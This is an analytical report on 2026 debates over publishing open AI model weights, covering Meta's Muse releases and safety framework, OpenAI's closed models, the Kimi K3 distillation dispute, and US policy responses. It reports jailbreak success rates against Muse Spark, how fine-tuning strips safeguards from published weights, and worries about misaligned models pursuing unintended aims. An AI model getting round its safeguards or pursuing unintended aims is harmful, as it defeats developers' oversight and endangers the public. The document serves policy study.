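The table shows each party's position at the start and end of 2025. Reasons marked as inferred are likely motives that the party did not state.

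| Party | Start of 2025 | End of 2025 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-1 public on permissive terms, later models closed | Grok 2.5 public on restrictive terms, Grok 3 promised | None given with the release |
| Google | Gemma open, Gemini closed | The same | Access for developers, with testing matched to ability |
| Anthropic | All models closed | The same, with stricter protection against theft | A developer cannot control published weights |
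| Moonshot | Main model closed | Main model open | To win back users (inferred) |
| Alibaba | Most models open, largest closed | The same | To sell cloud services (inferred) |
| DeepSeek | Best models open | The same, with risks acknowledged | Wider access at lower cost |
| LeCun | For open release | The same, after leaving Meta | Openness spreads knowledge, and fears of AI are exaggerated |
| Ng | For open release | The same, with more stress on China | Regulate applications; America could lose its lead |
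| Bengio | Against release at or above human level | The same, and for a halt to superintelligence | Attack may be easier than defence |
| Hinton | Against release of large models | The same, and for a halt to superintelligence | Publication removes the main obstacle to misuse |
| US government | Monitor, do not restrict | Encourage | Innovation, research and competition with China |
| European Union | Rules agreed but not yet in force | Partial exemption in force, except for systemic risk | Openness aids transparency but does not remove serious risk |
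| Chinese standards body | General guidance on AI safety | Explicit warning about open models | Flaws spread, and criminals can retrain models |

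## What Meta and OpenAI did with their strongest models in 2026

Meta and OpenAI both launched far more capable models in 2026. Zuckerberg had told investors in 2025 that Meta would keep sharing "leading open source models" but would not release everything. Meta published the weights of a small model in August and a large one in October, and each time kept a better model closed. OpenAI kept its strongest models closed as their hacking ability reached the top two levels of its own risk scale.

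### Muse Spark

Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, on 8 April 2026 and did not publish its weights. *Introducing Muse Spark* (Meta, 2026) described it as the first product of "a ground-up overhaul of our AI efforts". Anyone could use it in the Meta AI app, but only selected partners could build on it through an API. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made Spark even more proprietary than the models Meta's rivals sold. Zuckerberg still promised new open-source models in the Muse family, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

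Three weeks later Meta published test results that would have justified withholding the weights. Meta judged in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* that Spark without safeguards would probably count as "high risk" in chemistry and biology. It brought the rating down to "moderate or lower" by making the model refuse dangerous requests, detecting persistent misuse, and monitoring potential attackers. Refusals alone would have been a weak defence, because automated attackers that adapted over several turns of conversation got past Spark's content rules 44.6 per cent of the time, compared with 31.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Monitoring can catch some attackers who get past the refusals, but only on a service that Meta runs.

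This is a better safety argument for keeping a model closed than any Zuckerberg gave in 2025. But it may not have been Meta's reason, because the lab's leaders had reportedly discussed a closed flagship in July 2025, long before they had these results.

The same report contains evidence for publishing Spark. Meta tested Spark and three unnamed open models on the hardest steps in carrying out a chemical or biological attack. The strongest open model scored 56.3 on biological threats, above Spark's 50.0, and tied with it at 92.0 on operational execution. Spark led on chemical threats, by 66.7 to 53.3. So publishing Spark might have added only modest risk beyond that of existing open models, at least in biology, even though Meta considered Spark's absolute risk high.

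### New rules the day before

Meta replaced its February 2025 framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework on 7 April, the day before it launched Spark. The new framework keeps the three risk levels but changes what happens at each.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate | Release | Deploy |
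| Main standard for the upper levels | "Uniquely enable" or "significant uplift" | "Substantially contribute" |
| Loss of control | No threshold | Included |
| Who approves a release | Unnamed leaders | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |

Meta can now deploy a High model if safeguards demonstrably reduce its risk to the moderate level. The 2025 rules said "Do not release" for such models, but they also let Meta consider the risk that remained after mitigation, so the change is a smaller retreat than the wording suggests. The new standard may also cover more models, because a model "substantially contributes" to an attack if it is a material factor in it, a much lower bar than "uniquely enable".

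Meta also supplied some of the numbers that the 2025 framework lacked. In cybersecurity, Meta gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking exercises. If the model solves at least 75 per cent of the exercises in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and gives it harder tests. Otherwise it stays at the moderate level. This threshold is fairly low, because if attempts were independent, a model with only a 13 per cent chance of solving each exercise per attempt would reach it. Its chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.87^10, or about 75 per cent.

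Meta's illustrative standard for biology safeguards is that a model should refuse or safely answer at least 80 per cent of the requests in a test called BioTIER, and at least 40 per cent when testers use typical jailbreaks.

The framework's most important rule for open weights is that Meta must assume attackers can fine-tune any model it considers publishing. Meta also promises to train the model in the dangerous subject, to estimate the most that anyone could get out of it. This commits Meta in writing to the kind of test OpenAI calls malicious fine-tuning. Meta must update its safety report when a closed model becomes open, and it said when announcing the framework that the same standards applied to open and closed releases.

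These rules make it difficult to release the weights of a model like Spark, whose safeguards were refusals and monitoring. Meta would have to develop safeguards that survived fine-tuning, or find that the model was not high risk. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* rated the next version, like the first, as high risk before mitigations and moderate or lower afterwards.

Meta removed general-purpose AI from the baseline in its definition of "net new" but not in its definition of an uplift study, so a rival's release could still make a model's uplift look small.

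### Muse Glimmer and a promise

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on a laptop or a single consumer graphics chip. Meta released it under Apache 2.0, which is more permissive than any licence it had used for Llama. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* reports that Meta also promised to publish a version of Muse Spark 1.2, then its flagship, "in the coming weeks".

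Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gave the new model 35 points on the company's index of general ability, compared with 14 for Llama 4 Maverick, released 16 months earlier. Glimmer was slightly behind Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3.6 27B (38) and far behind Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.2 (57). The 22-point gap between Meta's open and closed models was about as large as its open models' gain since Llama 4.

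Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates the chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower, so publishing Glimmer did not test Meta's rules very hard. At this point Meta had the arrangement Google had used for years, with small models open and large ones closed, but the promise about Spark went further than that.

Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributes Meta's return to open weights to the surging cost of running AI and businesses' desire to control their models. Zuckerberg described the same needs in 2024, so Meta did not have to change its view of the danger to serve them again.

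### Zuckerberg's essay

On the same day, Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words that sets out a theory of why spreading AI widely makes it safer. The July 2025 letter had only one guarded paragraph on open source.

He argues that people's values conflict, so any single superintelligence would have to favour some people over others, and no amount of technical work could make it benevolent to everyone. In his view, safety has to come from a balance of power, in which many people and organisations have strong AI and hold each other in check. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he says, that person would win even when they were in the wrong, but if everybody had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, one person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use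 it to find and repair the flaws.

| Subject | July 2025 letter | August 2026 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Unspecified "novel safety concerns", and AI that replaces people | Control of superintelligence by a few people, companies or governments, or by AI itself |
| How people get AI | A personal assistant on Meta's devices | The same, free or cheap, plus some open models |
| Open source | Meta must be careful about what it releases | It helps prevent centralisation, and restricting it would be a mistake |
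| Other laboratories | They want to automate all valuable work | The most dangerous course is to train powerful models and keep them |
| Limits on what people can do with AI | Meta must be rigorous about reducing risks | Society should be "extremely careful" about restricting capabilities |
| Who controls releases | Not discussed | Meta's board approves the safety criteria |

A year after his 2025 call for care in releasing models, Zuckerberg urged care in restricting them. The idea behind this went back to at least 2024, when he argued that wide access would stop a few institutions from holding all the power. Meta also said in the 2025 letter that a free society required the company to empower people. But the letter raised that aim after a warning about safety, while the essay presents it as the main way to achieve safety.

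Zuckerberg does accept some limits in the essay. He wants agents to follow "important legal and safety boundaries" and says laboratories should continue to reduce biological and chemical risks in their models. He doubts that these risks are urgent, because people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He writes that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples begin to appear. PPC Land, a marketing news site, objects that he sets no threshold or decision procedure for such a change.

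The timing is a more serious problem for open weights. The first harmful example could be a disaster, and Meta could not recall the model that had helped cause it. Waiting for examples also fits poorly with Meta's framework, which is meant to find dangerous abilities before release.

The comparison with lawyers also fails here, because lawyers in a case can answer each other in front of a judge, but someone spreading a virus doesn't face an opponent until people are already ill. Bengio raised this objection to the same argument in 2024. In response, Zuckerberg proposes controlling the physical materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and speeding up the approval of new treatments, but both would help whether or not Meta published its models.

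His case is stronger on hacking, where defenders can use the same model to fix their software first. He notes that Hugging Face had recently used open models to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident. He also proposes that labs give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that it can secure critical systems before the public gets access. He therefore does not really want everyone to have equal power. He writes that the defenders who keep criminals in check must always have more power, and his plan depends on giving them a head start.

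### Access and control

The essay often treats access through an app as equivalent to having the weights, although app users still depend on Meta, as they would under Zuckerberg's 2025 plan. Matt Lane, of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, agreed with Zuckerberg that open source was important but told Fortune (2026) that only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI designed by Meta, even if that AI were fully open. He wanted as much competition as possible. According to PPC Land, Zuckerberg compares one person having superintelligence with everyone having it, and leaves out the more likely case in which everyone has some and a few have much more.

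The same ambiguity affects his remark that the most dangerous course is for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them "for themselves". Meta avoids this by putting its closed models in its apps, if he means models that the public cannot use at all. But if he means models whose weights nobody else has, Muse Spark was one that day.

Elsewhere in the essay he gives a good commercial reason for holding back the best model's weights at launch. Competitors copy innovations within months, he writes, so "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He also warns that any policy that delayed American releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead. Keeping delays under a month would leave little time for the tests in Meta's framework.

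The board's new role could matter more than the theory. In April, two executives had the power to approve releases. Under the arrangement Zuckerberg describes, independent directors approve the safety criteria and review whether each release meets them. He says this is because neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker on superintelligence. But he also acknowledges that its founder controls Meta, and he does not promise to publish the criteria or the board's reviews.

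Other critics rejected the whole approach. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called it a path of "human replacement and disempowerment" and wanted governments to pause advanced AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Zuckerberg would presumably reply that a pause leaves control with whoever is already ahead.

### Muse Spark Open

Meta kept its promise in mid-October, about two months after making it, by releasing Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. It accepts text and images, and Meta built it mainly for programming and for agents that carry out long tasks.

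In 2025 Zuckerberg suggested that some models were becoming too big to be worth sharing. Meta still published Muse Spark Open, which is about twice the size of the largest Llama it had published. At one byte per weight, the model needs 816 gigabytes of memory, which exceeds the combined capacity of ten H100 chips. Size was evidently not a decisive reason to withhold a model.

Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, calls Meta's model the strongest American open model "by quite some margin". He places it above GLM-5.2, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and behind GLM-5.3 (released in August) and Kimi K3 (released in July). Meta had told investors it would remain a leader in open source. By October 2026 it led in America, but the best Chinese models were still ahead. Those models also limited the marginal risk of Meta's release, since an attacker could already download a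 stronger one.

According to the model card, which Lambert quotes, Meta gave the open version additional safety training to make it "more robust against misuse as a standalone model". Meta recommends adding further safeguards, but a criminal can leave them out, just as they can leave out DeepSeek's filter for R1.

This training makes the published model harder to jailbreak. Meta promises in its framework to run a separate fine-tuning test, which concerns altered copies, before it releases any frontier model's weights. Muse Spark Open would count as a frontier model if it was at least as capable in chemistry and biology as the original Spark. The extra training doesn't indicate whether Meta ran the test. If the model was still high risk before safeguards, as Spark 1.0 and 1.1 had been, the test result matters much more than how often the published version refuses.

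### An older model under a strict licence

Muse Spark Open came out after the closed Muse Spark 1.3 and scored lower, so some people suspected that safety training had damaged it. Lambert thinks it is more likely a version of Spark 1.2 that lost only one point on the Artificial Analysis index. That fits Meta's August announcement that it would open a version of 1.2. If he is right, Meta waited roughly the two months that Zuckerberg considered valuable, and published its August flagship once it had a better one.

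The licence protects Meta's business in another way. Lambert summarises its main terms:

- Products that use the model must display "Built with Muse".
- A company needs a separate agreement to deploy the model if its whole business takes in more than $20 million a month.
- Users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy.
- The terms also cover the model's outputs and any models derived from it.

Companies may use the model freely for internal research and applications. The revenue limit comes to $240 million a year, so it affects far more companies than Llama's limit of 700 million monthly users did. A retailer with $300 million in annual sales would need Meta's agreement to put the model in a shopping assistant, even if the assistant earned nothing. Lambert says other developers use similar limits to get a share of the revenue when companies resell access to their models.

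The rule on outputs is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's August essay, which defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) described this as one way he was distinguishing Meta from OpenAI and Anthropic, which wanted government help against large-scale distillation. Two months later, Lambert found it legally unclear whether developers could safely train other models on the outputs of Muse Spark Open. He expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations, but a cautious company's lawyers may prefer Glimmer or a Chinese model with simpler terms.

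A few days before releasing Muse Spark Open, which trailed the best Chinese open models, Meta launched a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder. On the usual benchmarks, Lambert ranks Wonder behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

### OpenAI's closed models

After releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI kept the weights of its flagship models, including GPT-5, private. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (November 2025) classified the two gpt-oss models as non-frontier and noted that they had no safeguards designed to resist tampering. Customers could fine-tune some of OpenAI's older closed models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, but only through the company's own service.

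OpenAI's later open releases include gpt-oss-safeguard, from October 2025, a pair of models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to sort text by rules the user supplies, such as a website's content policies. OpenAI says in its technical report that it added no biological or cybersecurity data in this training, and concludes that the worst-case estimates by Wallace and colleagues still applied. That inference is reasonable for a narrow change to an existing model, but it would not work for a new model with greater abilities.

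Meanwhile, OpenAI's closed models became much better at hacking. In February 2026, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the model's system card. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the top level of the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI sold access to Astra but reserved its full hacking abilities for a small group of testers, a restriction it could not have imposed if it had published the weights.

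OpenAI had said in 2025 that it would test what others could turn an open model into, and that it could not take back a model's weights once it had released them. Keeping Astra closed is consistent with both statements. It would also have made commercial sense if Astra had been harmless, so the decision is little evidence of how much OpenAI values safety when it conflicts with profit.

### What they published and what they kept

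Meta's open and closed models were 22 points apart on the Artificial Analysis index in August. The index was revised in September, so October's scores are not directly comparable. Lambert's rankings suggest that Muse Spark Open narrowed the gap considerably, since it was probably a close relative of the model Meta had kept closed in August. Meta still had two better closed models, Spark 1.3 and Wonder.

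The gap at OpenAI was wider. Astra was about as good as Wonder, but every open model OpenAI had released was clearly weaker than Muse Spark Open. Lambert estimates that more than 20 Chinese open models were better than every Western open model except Muse Spark Open and Beam, a new model from the American start-up Reflection. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which had been among the strongest open models when they were released, ranked below all of those Chinese models.

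## The 2026 dispute over restricting open weights

A year after the White House published its plan to encourage open weights, some American officials were considering whether to ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The Beijing company Moonshot had prompted the debate by launching its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Within two weeks of the launch, the White House had accused Moonshot of copying an American model, dozens of technology companies had signed a letter defending open weights, and Anthropic's chief executive had denied wanting a ban.

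### Kimi K3

Reports give different release dates for K3 because Moonshot released it in two stages. It opened the model to customers on 16 July, the date given in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. It planned to publish the weights on 27 July, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). The White House made its accusation between those dates, before anyone could download the model.

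K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than three times as many as Meta's Muse Spark Open. Quartz (2026) reports that Moonshot said K3 outperformed every rival except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. K3 beat those two in blind tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), and it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on the voting site Arena. But MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* quotes Moonshot's admission of "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the two leaders. British and American government testers found K3 well behind the best closed models at hacking.

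The price worried American companies as much as the quality. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable, according to Fortune (2026). K3 was expensive by Chinese standards, since Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 and DeepSeek V4 cost 87 cents.

Some American companies already relied on earlier Kimi models. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had used one to help build its coding agent, and the delivery company DoorDash gave Kimi K2.6 some of its simpler work. Thinking Machines had used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for Inkling, one of the few strong American open models. A ban on Chinese models would therefore have disrupted American products, including Inkling.

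### The distillation charge

On 21 July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warned that the government could sanction foreign models built by stealing from American companies. The next day Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable," as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched quickly between ways of accessing American models so that their owners would not notice.

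Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had bought servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used more such chips in Thailand, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. He said lawful distillation, which developers use to make smaller and more efficient models, was an important part of open innovation.

In February, Anthropic had already accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of creating more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 3.4 million of those exchanges to Moonshot. Anthropic said the companies bought access from resellers, who spread the traffic over thousands of accounts and mixed it with ordinary customers' requests. If Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it. It said the companies then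 sent prompts designed to draw out particular skills, and either trained on the answers or had Claude produce large numbers of tasks.

The public evidence about K3 itself was thinner. Kratsios referred to information the government held, and researchers cited in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence for the claim. But Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its replies. That suggests K3's training data contained text written by Claude. It doesn't establish which Claude model wrote the text, or whether Moonshot obtained it through fake accounts, bought it from someone else or collected it from the web. Publishing the weights would let people test K3 more thoroughly, but it wouldn't show how Moonshot got the data.

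Moonshot was silent at first, according to the website Noqta, and the Chinese embassy called the charge unfounded. In a longer response later, which CSET translated, China's Ministry of Commerce said the Americans had no actual evidence and pointed out how soon Chinese models appeared after American ones. The short interval is poor evidence either way, because it left little time for copying, but copying could also have shortened it.

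The ministry also accused the US of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Thinking Machines' use of Kimi K2.5 is a partial example, but Moonshot had published that model for others to use, whereas Anthropic says Moonshot accessed Claude through fraudulent accounts. The American position is hypocritical if the objection is to learning from another model's answers, but not if it is to the deception.

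None of this bears directly on whether companies should publish weights. If Moonshot copied Fable, keeping K3 closed would not have made the copying less wrong. The published weights would be equally useful to a criminal whether or not Moonshot copied anything. The two questions became linked because the easiest way to punish Moonshot was to restrict a model that Americans wanted to download.

### Two letters to Washington

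American start-ups responded first. On 22 July, the day of Kratsios's post, the Little Tech Association sent a letter on behalf of 179 of them to Kratsios and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The newsletter AI Central reports that the start-ups said they needed access to foreign open models to stay in business, because they could not afford the leading American companies' prices.

The larger companies followed on Friday 24 July with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared in his first post on X. Nvidia's launch version has 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign it. Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that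 these three closed-model leaders would gain most from a crackdown.

That division lasted only a few days in OpenAI's case. Fortune (2026) found OpenAI on an expanded list that Microsoft posted. The letter had 77 signatories by 27 July, according to PPC Land, 235 by 2 August, according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026, *Open letters about AI development*), and more than 270 within two weeks of its launch, according to AI Central. The August version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), includes Google, OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic. Some later articles still describe Google and OpenAI as having refused to sign, which was true only at the launch.

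The signatories compare open weights to the open-source software of the 1980s, which now runs most of the internet. They argue that a hospital or factory can save money by using a small model for routine work and paying for a frontier model only when it needs one. They also repeat Zuckerberg's 2024 points about control of data and dependence on one supplier.

They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control of them. They respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot see. If everyone depends on a few closed models, one failure affects many people.

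Hugging Face's response to its 2026 break-in provides some support for the argument that open models help defenders. The company used a Chinese open model because the safeguards on closed models blocked the security work, according to *The Great AI Rift*, an NDTV opinion article. One case cannot show that defenders gain more than attackers overall, and this one provides no evidence about biology.

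The companies asked the government for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They also asked it not to confuse ordinary distillation with theft, but accepted that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models were a legitimate concern that targeted laws should address. The letter doesn't mention China, Moonshot or K3, so its signatories could agree on the principle without saying whether American companies should be free to use the model that had caused the argument. The start-ups had addressed that question plainly.

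### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei answered on 27 July, the day Moonshot had set for publishing K3's weights. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote in a post for Anthropic. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. This was a partial concession on competition, because he had called open source a red herring in 2025.

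He said the greater of his two main fears was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the US and use it to gain military superiority or repress its own people. He argued that it was irrelevant whether such a government published the weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret for its army and security services.

His second fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would have serious alignment problems, pursuing aims their developers did not intend. He thought open models could be riskier than closed ones in this respect, wherever they came from, because developers lose control of them. But he thought stopping American businesses from using them would not help, since the people to worry about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He acknowledged that such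 a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this "has never been my goal".

He proposed three measures instead:

- **Chips.** The US should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling. Amodei argued that China makes too few chips of its own to overtake the US without American ones.
- **Distillation.** The government should deter industrial-scale copying, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. He thought it could bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.
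- **Testing.** Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

He wrote that the tests would have to be global to work, so even the Chinese Communist Party would need to agree. He thought agreement might be possible on biological weapons because China also has an interest in preventing them.

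Amodei disputed the signatories' claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Like Bengio in 2024, he feared that in biology wide access would help attackers more, because defences against a new virus could take years to make and distribute. He did not claim to know the answer, and wanted tests to settle such questions.

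The British and American institutes that tested K3 shortly before its weights came out could not make Moonshot delay the release, which shows how little such tests achieve when they are voluntary.

### Who profits from each position

Anthropic's critics replied that its proposals suited its business. AI Central argues, correctly, that chip controls and action against distillation protect American laboratories' investment in training frontier models. Moonshot was selling a rival to Fable for less than a third of the price, and either measure would make such rivals harder to build.

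Mandatory testing could help Anthropic too, because open developers would find the same rule harder to meet. Meta, for example, lowered Muse Spark's risk rating partly by monitoring users, which no developer can do with a downloaded copy. The same model might therefore pass if its developer hosted it but fail if the weights were released.

The critics have shown that Anthropic would have reason to make these proposals even if they did nothing for safety, so its support is weak evidence that they work. They may still work, and outsiders can check most of what Amodei says. For example, if Kratsios is right that Moonshot went to the trouble of getting restricted chips, that supports Amodei's claim that Chinese developers need them. If a downloaded model is more dangerous than the same model behind a monitored service, a test that treats them differently is not rigged.

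Profit does not explain everything Amodei wrote. A ban on American use of Chinese models would have helped Anthropic's sales most directly, and he opposed it. Opposing it was fairly easy once so many of Anthropic's customers and partners had signed the letter. Still, the company had called for third-party testing in 2024, long before K3 threatened its prices.

Supporters of open weights also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells most of the chips that downloaded models run on. "Free AI should be great for chips," Huang said in August, according to NDTV. Nvidia would also lose sales under Amodei's first proposal. Meta still loses little by giving models away, and doing so hurts rivals that charge for theirs. Palantir had announced weeks before the letter that it would build custom open models with Nvidia for government agencies.

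This shows only that Nvidia would probably defend open weights whether or not they were safe, so Huang's assurance that they strengthen security should not count for much. The economic claims are easier to believe, partly because they come from the businesses that would benefit. If 179 start-ups say they need cheap models, their self-interest is evidence that cheap models are useful. But the start-ups are poor judges of the biological risk, since they would keep the savings while the harm from an epidemic would fall on everyone.

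Neither objection fully applies to OpenAI and Google, which both signed the letter even though they sell closed models and stood to gain from restrictions. They gave up little by signing, because the letter does not commit anyone to publish a model. Altman posted that he wanted America to win in both open and proprietary AI, and OpenAI was already pursuing both.

### What the government did

Officials disagreed. Bessent had threatened sanctions, while David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, saw K3 as a reason to regulate less and warned against "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *China blows past America on AI*, said that the White House and Congress were considering several proposals to ban or severely limit models like K3.

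The administration's new testing framework did not apply to open models. President Trump had signed an executive order on 3 June requiring a framework for testing advanced models before release, and officials previewed the framework to AI companies on 4 August. The White House did not plan to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), so the details come from people briefed on it.

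According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Participating companies give the government 30 days to review a model before release. During that time, they limit employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs. The framework states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release.

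The government reviews the models that a developer can still correct or switch off and exempts the ones that nobody can recall, which is almost the reverse of what the difference in risk would suggest. The exemption has a practical reason, since the strongest open models were Chinese and their developers had little reason to volunteer for review. But it also covers American developers of open models, who could easily take part, and it gives them a commercial advantage because a closed developer that cooperates may lose a month to the review.

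Officials may have seen the problem. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that they told the companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the possible restrictions on Chinese models were a separate matter of access and government purchasing, still under negotiation on 5 August.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, the bill in Congress that dealt most directly with open weights, would promote American open models. Republican congressman Gabe Evans introduced the bill, which would have the Commerce Department identify what stops people from adopting these models and help remove the obstacles. The department would also assess leading models from "foreign adversaries" for risks such as data theft, censorship and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and publish a comparison with American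 models. Evans's summary of the bill, in *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026), contains no ban.

The bill distinguishes models by country of origin, whereas Amodei would distinguish them by capability. As Evans describes it, the department would compare American models on adoption, cost and performance, but would examine only foreign models to see whether they help with weapons, even if an American model gave the same help.

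The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) overstates the bill's progress. A House subcommittee passed it on 1 September, but it still needed a full committee vote before it could reach the full House. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, is closer to Amodei's third proposal. It would require developers of frontier models to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review, with duties that depend on what a system can do. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that Jay Obernolte, the act's Republican co-author, hoped for a hearing in November.

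The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that by 1 December the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill to add audit requirements and might go ahead without Obernolte. Any bill that fails to pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 must be reintroduced.

Restrictions on chips advanced faster than restrictions on weights. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule addressing a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, as Kratsios said Moonshot had done in Thailand. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Of Amodei's three measures, chip restrictions were the closest to becoming law at the start of December, and they leave American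 companies free to download any model.

### Where the parties divide

| Question | Industry letter | Amodei | US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban open weights as a category? | No | No | Not in the testing framework or Evans's bill |
| Stop US companies using Chinese models? | Not mentioned | No | Under negotiation in August |
| Act against covert, large-scale distillation? | Yes, where it is unlawful | Yes | Sanctions threatened |
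| Test capable models before release? | Not requested | Mandatory, open and closed | Voluntary, closed only |
| Restrict chip sales to China? | Not mentioned | Yes | Some sales approved, tighter limits before Congress |

Amodei and the signatories both say that open models are useful, that nobody can recall them and that the law should deal with theft without outlawing distillation. Neither wants a general ban. They disagree mainly about what should happen before a developer publishes a very capable model. Amodei wants developers to be required to test it first. The signatories favour testing and think openness makes it easier, but they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

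Suppose a developer plans to release a model's weights, but a test finds that the model, once fine-tuned, helps half of a group of novices complete a dangerous laboratory procedure. Nobody has been hurt. Amodei doesn't specify what should follow a failed test, but a mandatory test would have little point unless somebody could block the release. The signatories do not say whether a test result counts as a demonstrated harm. If it does, they could accept most of what Amodei proposes. If only an actual attack counts, the government would have grounds to restrict the model only after its weights were public.
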